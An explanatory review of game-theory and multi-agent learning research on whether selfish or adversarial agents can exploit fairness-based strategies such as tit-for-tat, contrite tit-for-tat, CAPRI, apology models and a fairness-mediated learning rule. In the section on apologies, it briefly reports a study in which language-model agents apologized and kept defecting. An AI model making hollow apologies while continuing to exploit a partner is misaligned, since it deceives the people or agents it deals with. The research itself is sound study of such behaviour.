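# Can selfish or adversarial agents exploit adaptive fairness strategies in multi-agent learning?

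## What it means to exploit a fair agent

An adaptive fairness strategy is a rule for repeated dealings that responds to unequal payoffs. An agent that follows it gives way when it is ahead of its partner and retaliates when it is behind. Biologists and economists study such rules to explain how cooperation arises among animals and people. Researchers in multi-agent learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents adapt to one another at once, build them to improve outcomes. Two programs that each pursue only their own reward often settle on an outcome that is bad for both, and a program that also takes into account how the gains are divided can sometimes lead its partner to a better one. But if the partner knows the conditions under which the agent gives way, it can try to exploit the agent by bringing those conditions about.

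Whether selfish or adversarial agents can exploit a fair agent depends partly on what "exploit" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and an agent can be exploitable in one sense but not another.

### The donation game

Most of the theory uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose simplest version is the donation game. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Defecting changes neither payoff. Two cooperators therefore earn 1 each (the payoff R, for reward) and two defectors earn 0 each (P, for punishment). If only one player cooperates, the cooperator earns −1 (S, the sucker's payoff) and the defector earns 2 (T, for temptation). *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) uses these numbers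 in its main simulations.

A player saves 1 by defecting whatever the partner does, so defection is the best choice for both in a single round. Repetition changes this because the partner can respond in the next round. The relevant measure is then the average payoff per round over a long game.

A memory-one strategy looks only at the last round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each thing that can have happened: both cooperated, I cooperated and you defected, I defected and you cooperated, both defected. A fifth number gives the opening move where it matters. In this notation Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, writes constant defection as (0,0,0,0) and lists the classic strategies:

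- Tit-for-tat, (1,0,1,0), copies the partner's last move, and it opens with cooperation.
- Generous tit-for-tat, (1,x,1,x), does the same but forgives a defection with probability x.
- Win-stay lose-shift, (1,0,0,1), repeats its own last move after earning 1 or 2 and changes it after earning 0 or −1.

Tit-for-tat is a minimal adaptive fairness strategy. It cooperates after defecting on a cooperator and retaliates after a partner defects on it. It won both of political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, but *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* notes in its review of that work that the strategy copes badly with noise. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other and get an average payoff of 1/2 per round instead of 1. The usual fix is to make the strategy more generous. Two win-stay lose-shift players also recover from a mistake,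 since both defect once and then return to cooperation. But once win-stay lose-shift defects on a player who always cooperates, it keeps defecting. It retaliates when behind but doesn't return to cooperation when ahead, so it is a useful comparison but not a fair strategy.

One round of memory is enough to represent any opponent of a fair agent that follows a fixed memory-one rule. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) relies here on William Press and Freeman Dyson's result that a memory-one player's long-run payoff against any opponent equals its payoff against some memory-one opponent. A longer memory therefore gives the opponent no new way to hurt the agent. It may well help against an agent that is still learning, since that agent's rule changes with experience.

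### Fairness as a preference

The strategies above prescribe moves. Another way to build a fair agent is to change what it wants and let it work out the moves. The usual model is inequity aversion, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, give it in this form, where $x_i$ is agent i's own payoff and n the number of agents:

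$$u_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{x_j > x_i}(x_j - x_i) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{x_i > x_j}(x_i - x_j)$$

The α term represents envy and lowers the agent's utility for each partner who has more than it does. The β term represents guilt and lowers its utility for each partner who has less. People mind being behind more than being ahead, so modellers usually set α above β. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because an agent with a negative β would enjoy having more than others, and one with a β above 1 would throw away its own money to reduce its lead.

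In the donation game, these two terms lead an agent with enough guilt to match its partner's move, as tit-for-tat does by rule. Defecting on a cooperator brings 2 but opens a gap of 3, so it is worth 2 − 3β, which is less than the 1 from cooperating when β exceeds 1/3. Cooperating with a defector is worth −1 − 3α, always less than the 0 from defecting back. An agent with too little guilt still prefers to defect on a cooperator. At β = 0.3, a value common in early experiments, doing so is worth 1.1, compared with 1 for cooperating.

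Envy limits how badly a partner can treat such an agent, and a partner can learn where that limit is. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. An inequity-averse responder rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), or about 27% for α = 0.6. In *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) trained a program to make offers to such a responder. The program learned to keep 72.3 out of 100 on average, almost the most the responder would accept.

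### Three tests of exploitation

The simplest test of exploitation is relative loss, where the fair agent earns less than its partner. McAvoy and colleagues use "exploits" in this sense. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy a "rival" if it never suffers relative loss.

Absolute loss occurs when the fair agent earns less than its security value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the donation game the security value is 0, since a player who always defects never earns less than that. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) calls this quantity the maximin value and defines a fair bargain as one that gives both players equal gains above it. In the donation game that bargain is mutual cooperation, where each player earns 1.

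The last test is whether the partner has an incentive to exploit the fair agent, meaning that it earns more by doing so than by treating the agent fairly. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) uses this test. It calls an algorithm non-exploitable when the opponent has no incentive to play in a way that keeps the algorithm from earning more than some "fair" value. Murase and Baek's "partner" strategies also pass, because they cooperate fully with their own kind and no co-player can earn more against them than it would from mutual cooperation. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (2024) shows that such strategies exist for every repeated prisoner's dilemma and every memory length.

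A few matches show that the tests can give different results. When tit-for-tat plays a constant defector, it earns −1 in the first round while the defector earns 2, and both earn 0 in every later round. Over a long game, tit-for-tat's average loss per round approaches zero, and the defector has gained once but given up the payoff of 1 a round it could have earned by cooperating.

Suppose instead that generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections. Against the same defector, it cooperates in a third of rounds, so on average it loses 1/3 per round while the defector earns 2/3. Its relative and absolute losses are both permanent. But the defector would have earned 1 per round by cooperating, so it has no incentive to exploit.

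This holds for every possible partner. A partner that defects gains 1 in that round. In the next round, generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability x instead of with certainty, which lowers the partner's expected payoff by 2(1 − x). The partner therefore comes out ahead only if x is above 1/2. More generally, the limit on safe forgiveness is 1 minus the ratio of cooperation's cost to its benefit, and the equilibrium conditions that McAvoy and colleagues list for memory-one strategies give the same figure. If cooperation gave the partner 1.25 instead of 2, the limit would fall to 1/5, and a partner would gain by defecting against an agent that forgave a third of defections.

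An agent's partner can also gain by exploiting it when the agent suffers no absolute loss. McAvoy and colleagues paired a selfish learner, an agent that changes its strategy only when the change raises its own payoff, with a coercive learning rule designed to secure twice its partner's payoff. Over 100,000 runs, the coercive rule's average payoff was 1.18 and the selfish learner's was 0.59. Being selfish didn't protect the learner from exploitation, because although it did better than its security value of 0, its partner got more than it would have by treating the learner fairly.

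| Match | Agent's payoff per round | Partner's payoff per round | Relative loss | Absolute loss | Incentive to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, constant defector | 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| Generous tit-for-tat (x = 1/3), constant defector | −1/3 | 2/3 | yes | yes | no |
| Win-stay lose-shift, constant defector | −1/2 | 1 | yes | yes | break-even |
| Generous tit-for-tat (x = 2/3), constant defector | −2/3 | 4/3 | yes | yes | yes |
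| Selfish learner, coercive rule | 0.59 | 1.18 | yes | no | yes |

In the donation game, an agent that suffers an absolute loss always suffers a relative loss too, because cooperation gives the recipient more than the cooperator gives up, so the two payoffs never sum to less than 0. In other games, an agent can suffer an absolute loss without a relative one. In the snowdrift game, for example, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both agents, worse even than cooperating while the other defects. Two agents that keep retaliating against each other earn equal payoffs, and both fall below their security value.

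Passing all three tests at once is hard when players make mistakes. In Murase and Baek's example, Alice must forgive Bob's accidental defection to keep cooperation going and punish his deliberate one to avoid falling behind, but she can't tell which it was. They found no deterministic strategy with one round of memory that does both.

### Four kinds of opponent

The fixed defector plays the same way whatever the fair agent does. Since the agent can't change its behavior, all that matters is how much the agent loses, and continued generosity only adds to the loss. Much of online learning theory assumes this kind of opponent. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that the field's standard measure, external regret, treats the sequence of losses as fixed and so does not fully capture opponents whose play depends on the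 history.

A selfish learner responds to incentives, so the incentive to exploit is the most important test against it. When generous tit-for-tat forgives a third of defections, a partner's payoff rises steadily from 2/3 to 1 as it cooperates more often, so a learner that follows its own payoff drifts towards cooperation. The fair agent takes losses while the learner is still defecting, but they end once the learner cooperates. When it forgives two thirds of defections, the partner's payoff falls as it cooperates more often, and the same learner drifts towards constant defection.

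Another kind of adversary knows the agent's rule and wants to profit from it. If the rule is fixed and leaves no incentive to exploit, knowing it doesn't help, because the adversary's best reply is to cooperate. Knowing the rule helps a good deal if the agent has a known breaking point, like the 27% in the ultimatum game, or if the agent is still learning and the adversary can influence what it learns. Extortionate strategies, which fix the adversary's surplus at a multiple of its partner's, exploit learners through this influence.

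An adversary willing to sacrifice its own payoff to do harm is the hardest to deter, because removing the incentive to exploit does not stop it. Against tit-for-tat, an adversary that always defects gets 1 less per round than if it cooperated, and the fair agent also loses 1. Against generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/3, the adversary gives up only 1/3 per round and the fair agent loses 4/3, so each unit the adversary gives up does four times as much harm. At x = 1/2 the adversary gives up nothing. Such an opponent is plausible. In their survey, de Jong and colleagues describe experiments in which people paid to reduce a free-rider's earnings though they knew they would never meet again, and warn that some agents in open systems may aim only to disrupt.

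### One partner and a whole population

Tit-for-tat never earns more than its partner in a match, yet it can take over a population. In an eleven-round game against a constant defector, tit-for-tat ends with −1 and the defector with 2. But two tit-for-tat players earn 11 each, and two defectors earn nothing. Once more than one player in ten uses tit-for-tat, it earns more on average than defection, even though it loses every match against a defector. McAvoy and colleagues found that the same can be true of a fairness-based learning rule if players have enough time to learn. When players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, selfish learners displaced the fair ones. With somewhat more chances, selfish learners could still out-earn fair learners in a match, but they could no longer invade a population of them, because fair learners did so well with each other. Earning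 less than an opponent is therefore weak evidence that a strategy will die out.

A strategy that no one can exploit may still disappear. In a population where everybody cooperates, unconditional cooperators do as well as reciprocators, so nothing keeps their numbers down. Nowak finds that cooperation typically collapses this way: the population drifts from reciprocators toward more lenient strategies, which defectors can then exploit. How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on population size. In his simulations of the donation game under strong selection, populations of 1,000 with mutation rates between 0.5% and 5% stayed cooperative nearly all the time, because a steady supply of different strategies slowed the drift. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the cooperative spells.

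### Why the question is open

Researchers have tested most fair learners against only the two easier kinds of opponent, those that never change and those that pursue their own payoff. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) gave all their learning agents the same fairness parameters, so no selfish or hostile learner took part. McAvoy and colleagues tested their fair learner against selfish learners, copies of itself and fixed strategies. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that does well across diverse settings. They also observe that the wider field's earlier conclusions typically rest on a small and somewhat arbitrary set of rivals. Pedersen and Crandall (2026) still describe learning to adapt to arbitrary unknown associates, in games that mix common and conflicting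 interests, as an unsolved challenge. Success against a selfish learner shows that a fair agent can reward cooperation, but it gives little information about how the agent would fare against an opponent who has studied its rule, and even less about one who will accept a loss to hurt it.

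## Strategies that make amends after wronging a partner

An agent that punishes every defection will eventually punish an accidental one. Between two tit-for-tat players, this starts the alternating revenge described earlier, which halves their payoffs. If Alice defects by mistake in round 1, Bob copies her defection in round 2, while Alice copies his cooperation from round 1. They swap roles in round 3 and keep swapping every round until one of them makes another mistake.

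Generosity ends a cycle of retaliation, but a generous agent also keeps forgiving a partner who defects on purpose. With contrition, the player who defected without provocation ends the cycle instead, by accepting one punishment without retaliating.

### Good standing

To do this, both players must know whose defection was unprovoked. The economist Robert Sugden proposed a way of keeping track in 1986, and Robert Boyd took it up in 1989. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) sets out the rules. Each player has either good or bad standing, and starts with good standing. Cooperating always gives a player good standing. Defecting gives it bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its partner was in bad standing. Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless it is in good standing and its partner is not.

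Here is Alice's mistake again under both strategies, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Round | Tit-for-tat (Alice, Bob) | Contrite tit-for-tat (Alice, Bob) | Standing under the contrite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D by mistake, C | D by mistake, C | Alice bad, Bob good |
| 2 | C, D | C, D | both good |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | both good |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | both good |

The two columns differ from round 3 onward. A tit-for-tat Alice retaliates for Bob's defection, but a contrite Alice does not, because Bob was entitled to defect. Over rounds 1 and 2, each player earns a total of 1 instead of the 2 they would have earned without the accident, so they share the loss equally.

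Contrition of this kind is hard to fake because standing depends on a player's actions, not its claims. As long as contrite tit-for-tat makes no mistakes, it stays in good standing, and its partner is in bad standing exactly when the partner has just defected. Under these conditions it plays exactly like tit-for-tat, so a constant defector gains on it only once. Its partner also has no incentive to exploit it. Boerlijst and colleagues report Sugden's result that, when players occasionally make the wrong move, any strategy that departs from the contrite rule does worse against a contrite player than one that follows it.

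Contrite tit-for-tat also spread in simulated populations. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 runs with only constant defectors, introduced random new strategies about once every hundred steps, and made one move in a thousand go wrong. With payoffs of T = 5.5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, 79 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it. The other 21 ended with a related strategy called Remorse, which cooperates after its own wrongdoing or after mutual cooperation. When they lowered the temptation payoff T to 3.5, 71 runs ended with contrite tit-for-tat or its variants, 20 with win-stay lose-shift or its variants, and nine with a strategy called Weakling or its variants. Weakling cooperates only when in bad standing, so a population of Weaklings alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

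### CAPRI and the friendly rivals

A player can't work out standing from a limited record of moves. In a long feud of alternating defections, only the player who defected first is in bad standing, and that defection may be too old for any fixed-length memory to include. Murase and Baek looked for strategies that remember only recent moves but still repair mistakes without earning less than the other player.

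They call a strategy a friendly rival if it is both a partner and a rival in the senses introduced earlier. With two rounds of memory, 8 of 65,536 deterministic strategies qualify. With three rounds, a supercomputer search found about 7 trillion among 18 quintillion. From these Murase and Baek picked one that people could follow, and named it CAPRI after its five rules:

1. Cooperate if both players cooperated in all three remembered rounds.
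2. Accept punishment, by continuing to cooperate, after your own mistaken defection from mutual cooperation.
3. Punish a partner who defects from mutual cooperation by defecting once, then cooperate again if the partner accepted it.
4. Recover cooperation when either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In every other case, defect.

Two CAPRI players repair a single mistake in two rounds, exactly as two contrite players do. As mistakes become rarer, the share of rounds in which they both cooperate approaches 100%.

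These rules need at least three rounds of memory. Suppose Bob defects, cooperates while Alice punishes him, and then defects again. If Alice remembers only two rounds, she sees that she defected and then Bob did, which is also what she would see if she had defected by mistake and Bob had punished her. She therefore accepts his second defection as a punishment, and after cooperating for a round, Bob can start again. He defects twice for each time Alice punishes him. With a third round of memory, Alice can see that Bob defected first.

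Murase and Baek use a finite check to prove that no opponent can beat CAPRI in the long run. CAPRI chooses each move based on the last three rounds, which have 64 possible histories. The opponent can cooperate or defect, so each history leads to two possible next ones. A long game keeps returning to earlier histories, so it consists of closed loops plus a short remainder. The players' payoffs differ only in rounds where one of them defects alone. For each loop, Murase and Baek count the rounds in which CAPRI defects alone and subtract those in which the opponent does. If the result is never negative, the opponent cannot gain on CAPRI by repeating any sequence of moves. It can still take a fixed lead early on, but that lead, averaged per round, falls to zero over a long game.

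This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's memory, skill or knowledge. Studying CAPRI's rules gives an adversary no additional loops to choose from, and Murase and Baek suggest that a player could announce the strategy publicly.

The proof shows that CAPRI never earns less than its opponent, which rules out relative loss. In the donation game, it also rules out any incentive to exploit CAPRI. The two players' average payoffs in that game add up to at most 2, so an opponent that never earns more than CAPRI can't earn more than 1, which it could get by cooperating. The proof rules out absolute loss in the donation game too, because absolute loss never occurs there without relative loss. It doesn't rule out absolute loss in the snowdrift game, where CAPRI responds to a constant defector by constantly defecting and earns less than it would by cooperating.

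An adversary that wants only to do harm can still harm CAPRI. But since CAPRI earns at least as much as its opponent, the opponent must give up at least 1 point for every point it takes away from CAPRI, compared with 1/4 point against generous tit-for-tat with x = 1/3. All these guarantees are exact only in the limit of very rare mistakes. At any positive error rate, each mistake may give the opponent another small lead.

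CAPRI is less fair to partners who never retaliate. Murase and Baek wanted a strategy that earns strictly more than an unconditional cooperator, to prevent the drift toward leniency described earlier. In their table of moves, CAPRI cooperates for one round after it defects by mistake. If the partner punishes it in that round, both return to cooperation. An unconditional cooperator doesn't punish it, so the fifth rule applies and CAPRI defects until at least two more mistakes happen close together. In the donation game it then earns 2 per round while its partner loses 1. Contrite tit-for-tat would have gone back to cooperating. CAPRI therefore makes amends only to partners who punish it, and a selfish agent could adopt it to exploit partners who don't retaliate.

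Murase and Baek simulated populations in which CAPRI competed with strategies that respond only to the partner's last move. By default, the populations had 50 members, the benefit-to-cost ratio was 3, and one move in a thousand went wrong. CAPRI was the most abundant strategy at every error rate they tried, and it dominated across almost the full range of population sizes and benefits. However, its competitors had much shorter memories, and Murase and Baek supplied CAPRI ready-made as one of the possible mutants. In *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2023) later wrote that it was unclear whether friendly rivals would emerge in an evolving population at all.

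### When the two sides disagree about who started it

Contrition works much less well when one player misreads a move than when a player makes the wrong move and both see it correctly. Suppose Bob cooperates and Alice, who is also contrite, sees a defection. She punishes him, believing she is entitled to. Bob sees an unprovoked defection and punishes her in the next round. Alice thought they were even, so she takes his punishment for a new offense. Boerlijst and colleagues show that the two end up alternating defections just as two tit-for-tat players do, with the same loss, even though each follows the contrite rule perfectly and is in good standing by their own count.

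CAPRI does worse here. Its table of moves implies that, after the same misreading, Alice and Bob take turns defecting for three rounds. By then neither player's memory matches any of the first four rules, so both defect. They keep earning 0 until one cooperates by accident, which triggers the fourth rule. If misread moves are about as common as wrong moves, the players could spend much of the game in this state. The proof that CAPRI cooperates with itself covers only mistakes that both players see.

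Boerlijst and colleagues found that one strategy, Prudent Pavlov, survives both kinds of error. It is a variant of win-stay lose-shift that returns to cooperation after a defection only once both players have defected for two rounds. It keeps track of its own past defections but not of its partner's standing, so the players have less to disagree about. However, it lacks some of contrite tit-for-tat's protection against exploitation. It cooperates with a constant defector every third round, so in the donation game it loses an average of 1/3 per round while the defector gains 2/3. This loss is lasting, both in absolute terms and relative to the defector, though the defector would earn more by cooperating. Prudent Pavlov also exploits unconditional cooperators without limit, so it is not a fair strategy.

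### Amends in larger groups

With three players, a move can be ambiguous even when everyone sees it correctly. If Bob defects on Charlie, Alice has to decide whether he is punishing an earlier mistake or attacking. Murase and Baek (2021) address this in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* with a version of CAPRI for groups of any size. In their game, each player keeps a token or puts it in a common pool. The pool grows by a factor smaller than the number of players, and everyone gets an equal share.

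The group version compares how often each player has defected since everyone last cooperated. Those who have defected most accept punishment by contributing while the others defect, until the counts are equal. If Alice defects by mistake in a group of three, Bob and Charlie both defect in the next round while she contributes, and all three then return to cooperation. If Alice and Bob make the same mistake together, Charlie punishes them both at once. The strategy also defects whenever the counts differ too much, so no group of opponents can repeatedly make it contribute alone. No opponent can earn more than it does in the long run.

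In a game with n players, a friendly rival needs a memory of at least n rounds. Murase and Baek's strategy uses 2n − 1, which is five rounds for three players and 19 for ten. This is just enough to repair n − 1 mistakes, even if they come every other round and each interrupts the repair of the one before. Their simulations covered only groups of two and three, and in the 2020 preprint of the same paper they concede that large groups with a realistic rate of mistakes may need revised rules.

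### Apologies that cost too little

A contrite or CAPRI player makes amends by cooperating while the partner defects, so an exploiter who does the same gives back what it took. But if agents make amends by a separate act, such as apologizing or paying compensation, an exploiter may be able to defect, apologize and defect again.

Luís Moniz Pereira, The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues have modelled apology as a payment, γ, from the offender to the victim. Suppose a forgiving agent plays a donation game in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, and it keeps cooperating as long as its partner pays γ for each defection. A partner who defects and pays every round earns 2 − γ, and the agent earns γ − 1. The partner could have earned 1 by cooperating, so it gains from defecting and apologizing only if γ is below 1, the cost of cooperating. The agent has a net loss over the same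 range, and it earns less than its partner whenever γ is below 1.5.

| Payment per defection | Forgiving agent's payoff | Repeat offender's payoff | Relative loss | Absolute loss | Incentive to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no | no | no |

Words alone amount to a payment of 0, and *From Apology to Action* (2026) found language-model agents that apologized and went on defecting.

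Requiring a large payment with each apology deters fake apologies but doesn't lead players to apologize. *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues, simulated populations of 100 players with a payment of 2, an average of ten rounds per match and a 5% chance of a wrong move. Players who defected and never apologized took over the population 48% of the time, compared with 23% for honest apologizers. By the paper's calculation, apologizers could hold their own against these defectors only if the benefit of cooperating were more than six times its cost.

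Han and colleagues then let apologizers propose an agreement before the first round, at a cost of 1. Under the agreement, a player who defected without apologizing had to pay 2.5, and the match ended. Honest apologizers now dominated the population 75% of the time. Most of the protection therefore came from the penalty, which someone has to enforce. Han and colleagues assume that offenders pay it.

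Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, calculated how large the payment should be when such agreements exist. They again used 100 players and ten rounds on average, but proposing an agreement cost 0.25 and breaking it cost 4. The payment has to exceed 1 to beat players who propose agreements and then defect. It has to reach about 1.19 to beat those who accept agreements and then defect, because the honest proposer must also recover part of the cost of proposing. When the payment was below 1, fake apologizers took over, and there was less cooperation than when players took revenge after a broken agreement. Very high payments also failed, because one move in ten went wrong and honest players therefore had to apologize often. Once an apology cost about 7, revenge was again the better strategy.

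An apology can also work if it is hard to fake. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, modelled players who stop cooperating for good after a defection unless the offender apologizes convincingly. "Fakers" always defect and then apologize, and their apologies succeed only some of the time. Even when apologizing lowers both players' payoffs equally, an honest player gains a long period of cooperation from it, while a faker gains only one more chance to defect before having to apologize again. Honest apology was therefore most likely to evolve when interactions were long, apologizing lowered payoffs by a small or moderate amount, and guilt was hard to fake. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) also concludes, from several models of this kind, that an apology has to lower the apologizer's payoff, be hard to fake, or both.

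### Guilt among players who feel none

Guilt can also work without an apology, as a private loss of payoff that makes a player change its behavior. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) have guilt-prone and guiltless players play the donation game for ten rounds. Their model has no accidental moves, so guilt only reforms deliberate defectors. A guilt-prone player defects in the first round, loses payoff because it feels guilty, and cooperates from then on.

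Players who feel guilty whatever their partner does are easy to exploit. Against a guiltless defector, such a player cooperates for nine rounds without return and loses at least 0.9 per round, while the defector earns 1.8. It fails all three tests because it feels guilt as a fair agent does but never retaliates. These players died out in populations where everyone could meet everyone else.

A second type of player feels guilty only if its partner does too, and goes on defecting otherwise. Checking what the partner feels lowers a player's payoff. If the reduction is small, these players can beat guiltless defectors, and they were most common when guilt lowered payoffs about as much as cooperating did. If guilt lowers payoffs less than that, players who feel guilty and defect anyway do better. But once most of the population is guilt-prone, checking is a waste, and players who skip it spread.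 Guiltless defectors can then exploit the players who don't check, and the cycle starts over.

The result changes when players interact with only a small part of the population. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 players on a grid, each interacting with four neighbors. When checking reduced a player's payoff by 0 or 0.1, players with conditional guilt dominated as long as guilt reduced their payoff by about 1 to 8. On networks of 1,000 players where a few had many more connections than the rest, and with the benefit of cooperating raised to 4, even players who felt guilty unconditionally became common. They were no better at resisting a defector than before, but they met fewer defectors because they lived in clusters of cooperative neighbors.

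## A learner that weighs fairness against joint payoff

Contrite tit-for-tat and CAPRI are fixed strategies, with every move worked out in advance. In 2021, McAvoy and colleagues instead gave a learning agent two goals, a high joint payoff and a small gap between the players' payoffs, and let it find a strategy by trial and error. They call this learning rule fairness-mediated team learning.

### Two goals and a changing weight

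The fair learner searches for a strategy in the same way as a selfish learner. Both play memory-one strategies. At each learning step, one of the two players considers a slightly different strategy, in which no probability of cooperating has moved by more than 0.1. It compares the long-run payoffs under the old and new strategies, assuming that its partner stays the same. A selfish learner switches if its own payoff would rise. The fair learner applies one of two objectives, where $\pi_X$ is its own average payoff and $\pi_Y$ is its partner's:

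$$V_E = \pi_X + \pi_Y \qquad\qquad V_F = -\,|\pi_X - \pi_Y|$$

The first objective is efficiency, the sum of the two payoffs. The second is fairness, which is highest, at 0, when both players earn the same. For each comparison, the learner picks efficiency with probability ω and fairness with probability 1 − ω, where

$$\omega = \exp\left(-\frac{(\pi_X - \pi_Y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The parameter σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates, and McAvoy and colleagues used σ = 0.1 in the donation game. At that value, the learner always picks efficiency when payoffs are equal. It does so 88% of the time when payoffs differ by 0.05, half the time when they differ by about 0.12, and only 1% of the time when they differ by 0.3.

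The learner penalizes the payoff gap equally whoever is ahead, which in the inequity-aversion model means equal weights on guilt and envy. Its own payoff matters only through its effect on the joint payoff and the gap. The learner doesn't need to know its partner's exact strategy, but it does need accurate information about the partner's payoffs to tell whether a change would raise the joint payoff or narrow the gap. An adversary might try to falsify that information.

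### From mutual defection to cooperation

Suppose a fair learner and a selfish learner both start by always defecting, so that each earns 0. Because their payoffs are equal, the fair learner considers only efficiency. If it occasionally cooperates, it loses 1 each time and its partner gains 2, so the joint payoff rises and it accepts the change. The selfish learner keeps defecting because that is still its best reply. But each cooperation opens a payoff gap of 3. Once the fair learner cooperates more than a few percent of the time, it decides most comparisons by fairness and begins to accept changes that make it cooperate less.

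These opposing revisions keep the fair learner's strategy changing. While its partner always defects, only two of its four probabilities affect the payoffs, those that apply after the partner defects. The other two, which govern its response to cooperation, drift at random as it accepts changes to the first two. Eventually the fair learner happens on a strategy that rewards cooperation enough for the selfish learner to gain by cooperating more. If the strategy responds only to the partner's last move, the fair learner must be over 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, the same limit as for generous tit-for-tat. From then on, the fair learner also raises the joint payoff by cooperating more. When both always cooperate, the joint payoff is at its maximum and the payoff gap is zero, so the fair learner accepts no further changes.

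McAvoy and colleagues prove that a pair that includes a fair learner can't settle at mutual defection in the donation game. Two selfish learners that started at mutual defection stayed there.

In 100,000 simulations from random starting strategies, about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others ended in mutual defection. When one player was a fair learner, more than 99% of pairs reached mutual cooperation. Cooperation was almost complete even when its benefit was only modestly larger than its cost. The final strategies varied widely, but in most of these runs both players always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation.

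### What each goal contributes

McAvoy and colleagues then tested variants of the rule against a selfish learner. A learner that cared only about efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally while its partner defected, which is the worst possible result for the learner and fails all three tests of exploitation. A learner that cared only about fairness got equal payoffs, but often with a lot of defection on both sides, because mutual defection already leaves no payoff gap to reduce. A third variant combined fairness with the learner's own payoff instead of the joint payoff, and did about as badly as a second selfish learner. The efficiency goal therefore gets cooperation started, and the fairness goal keeps the partner from taking all the gains.

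The rule also did well in other games, but not all. In a stag hunt, both players do best if they both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone gets the worst payoff. In the hero game, the players do best by choosing different actions, but one then earns more than the other. The table gives the share of simulations that ended close to an efficient outcome or a fair one.

| Game | Efficient: two selfish learners | Efficient: one fair, one selfish | Fair: two selfish learners | Fair: one fair, one selfish |
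|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, taking turns is best | 5% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperating alone lowers the joint payoff | 3% | 20% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt, cooperating alone raises the joint payoff | 63% | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Stag hunt, cooperating alone lowers the joint payoff | 38% | 60% | over 99% | over 99% |
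| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation is best | 25% | 98% | 27% | over 99% |
| Snowdrift, taking turns is best | over 99% | over 99% | 22% | over 99% |
| Hero game | over 99% | over 99% | 32% | over 99% |

The results are weakest in games where the joint payoff is lower when one player cooperates alone than when both defect. In these games, the fair learner won't start cooperating with a partner that always defects, because doing so would lower the joint payoff. Even two fair learners can stay at mutual defection, since each revises its strategy separately and one would have to cooperate first.

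Equal payoffs are also a poor standard of fairness when the players have different amounts to give. In one simulation, the fair learner's cooperation was worth 2 to its partner, and the partner's cooperation was worth 5 to the learner. Each player gave up 1 to cooperate, so mutual cooperation left the learner with 4 and the partner with 1. For such games, McAvoy and colleagues wrote a version of the rule that compares each player's payoff with what it would earn if the two swapped strategies. Mutual cooperation counts as fair under that standard because both players give up the same amount, and over 99% of runs reached it.

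### Selection between learning rules

To see which learning rule would spread, McAvoy and colleagues calculated the average payoff of each rule against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps. They entered these averages into the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which a type's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average.

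This model produced the earlier result that selfish learning wins the donation game below about 20 learning steps. Between about 20 and 60 steps, the outcome depended on which rule was more common at the start. Beyond about 60, fair learning took over whatever its starting share. In simulations of fully converged learning, it spread from one player in a thousand.

In all the games studied, a selfish learner earned at least as much on average as the fair learner it played. Fair learners still took over in the donation game, because two selfish learners usually end up defecting against each other and earning nothing. Fair learners also have an advantage when players interact with only a few neighbors, because clusters of fair learners earn more than clusters of selfish ones.

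Selfish learning can still prevail in the hero game and in the version of the snowdrift game where taking turns is best. Two selfish learners already reach an efficient outcome in these games, but one of them typically gets the larger share. Selection in this model acts on a rule's average payoff, so the unequal split does not put the selfish rule at a disadvantage. Fair learners also take longer to settle, which puts them at a clear disadvantage over short periods, but over long periods neither rule has much advantage.

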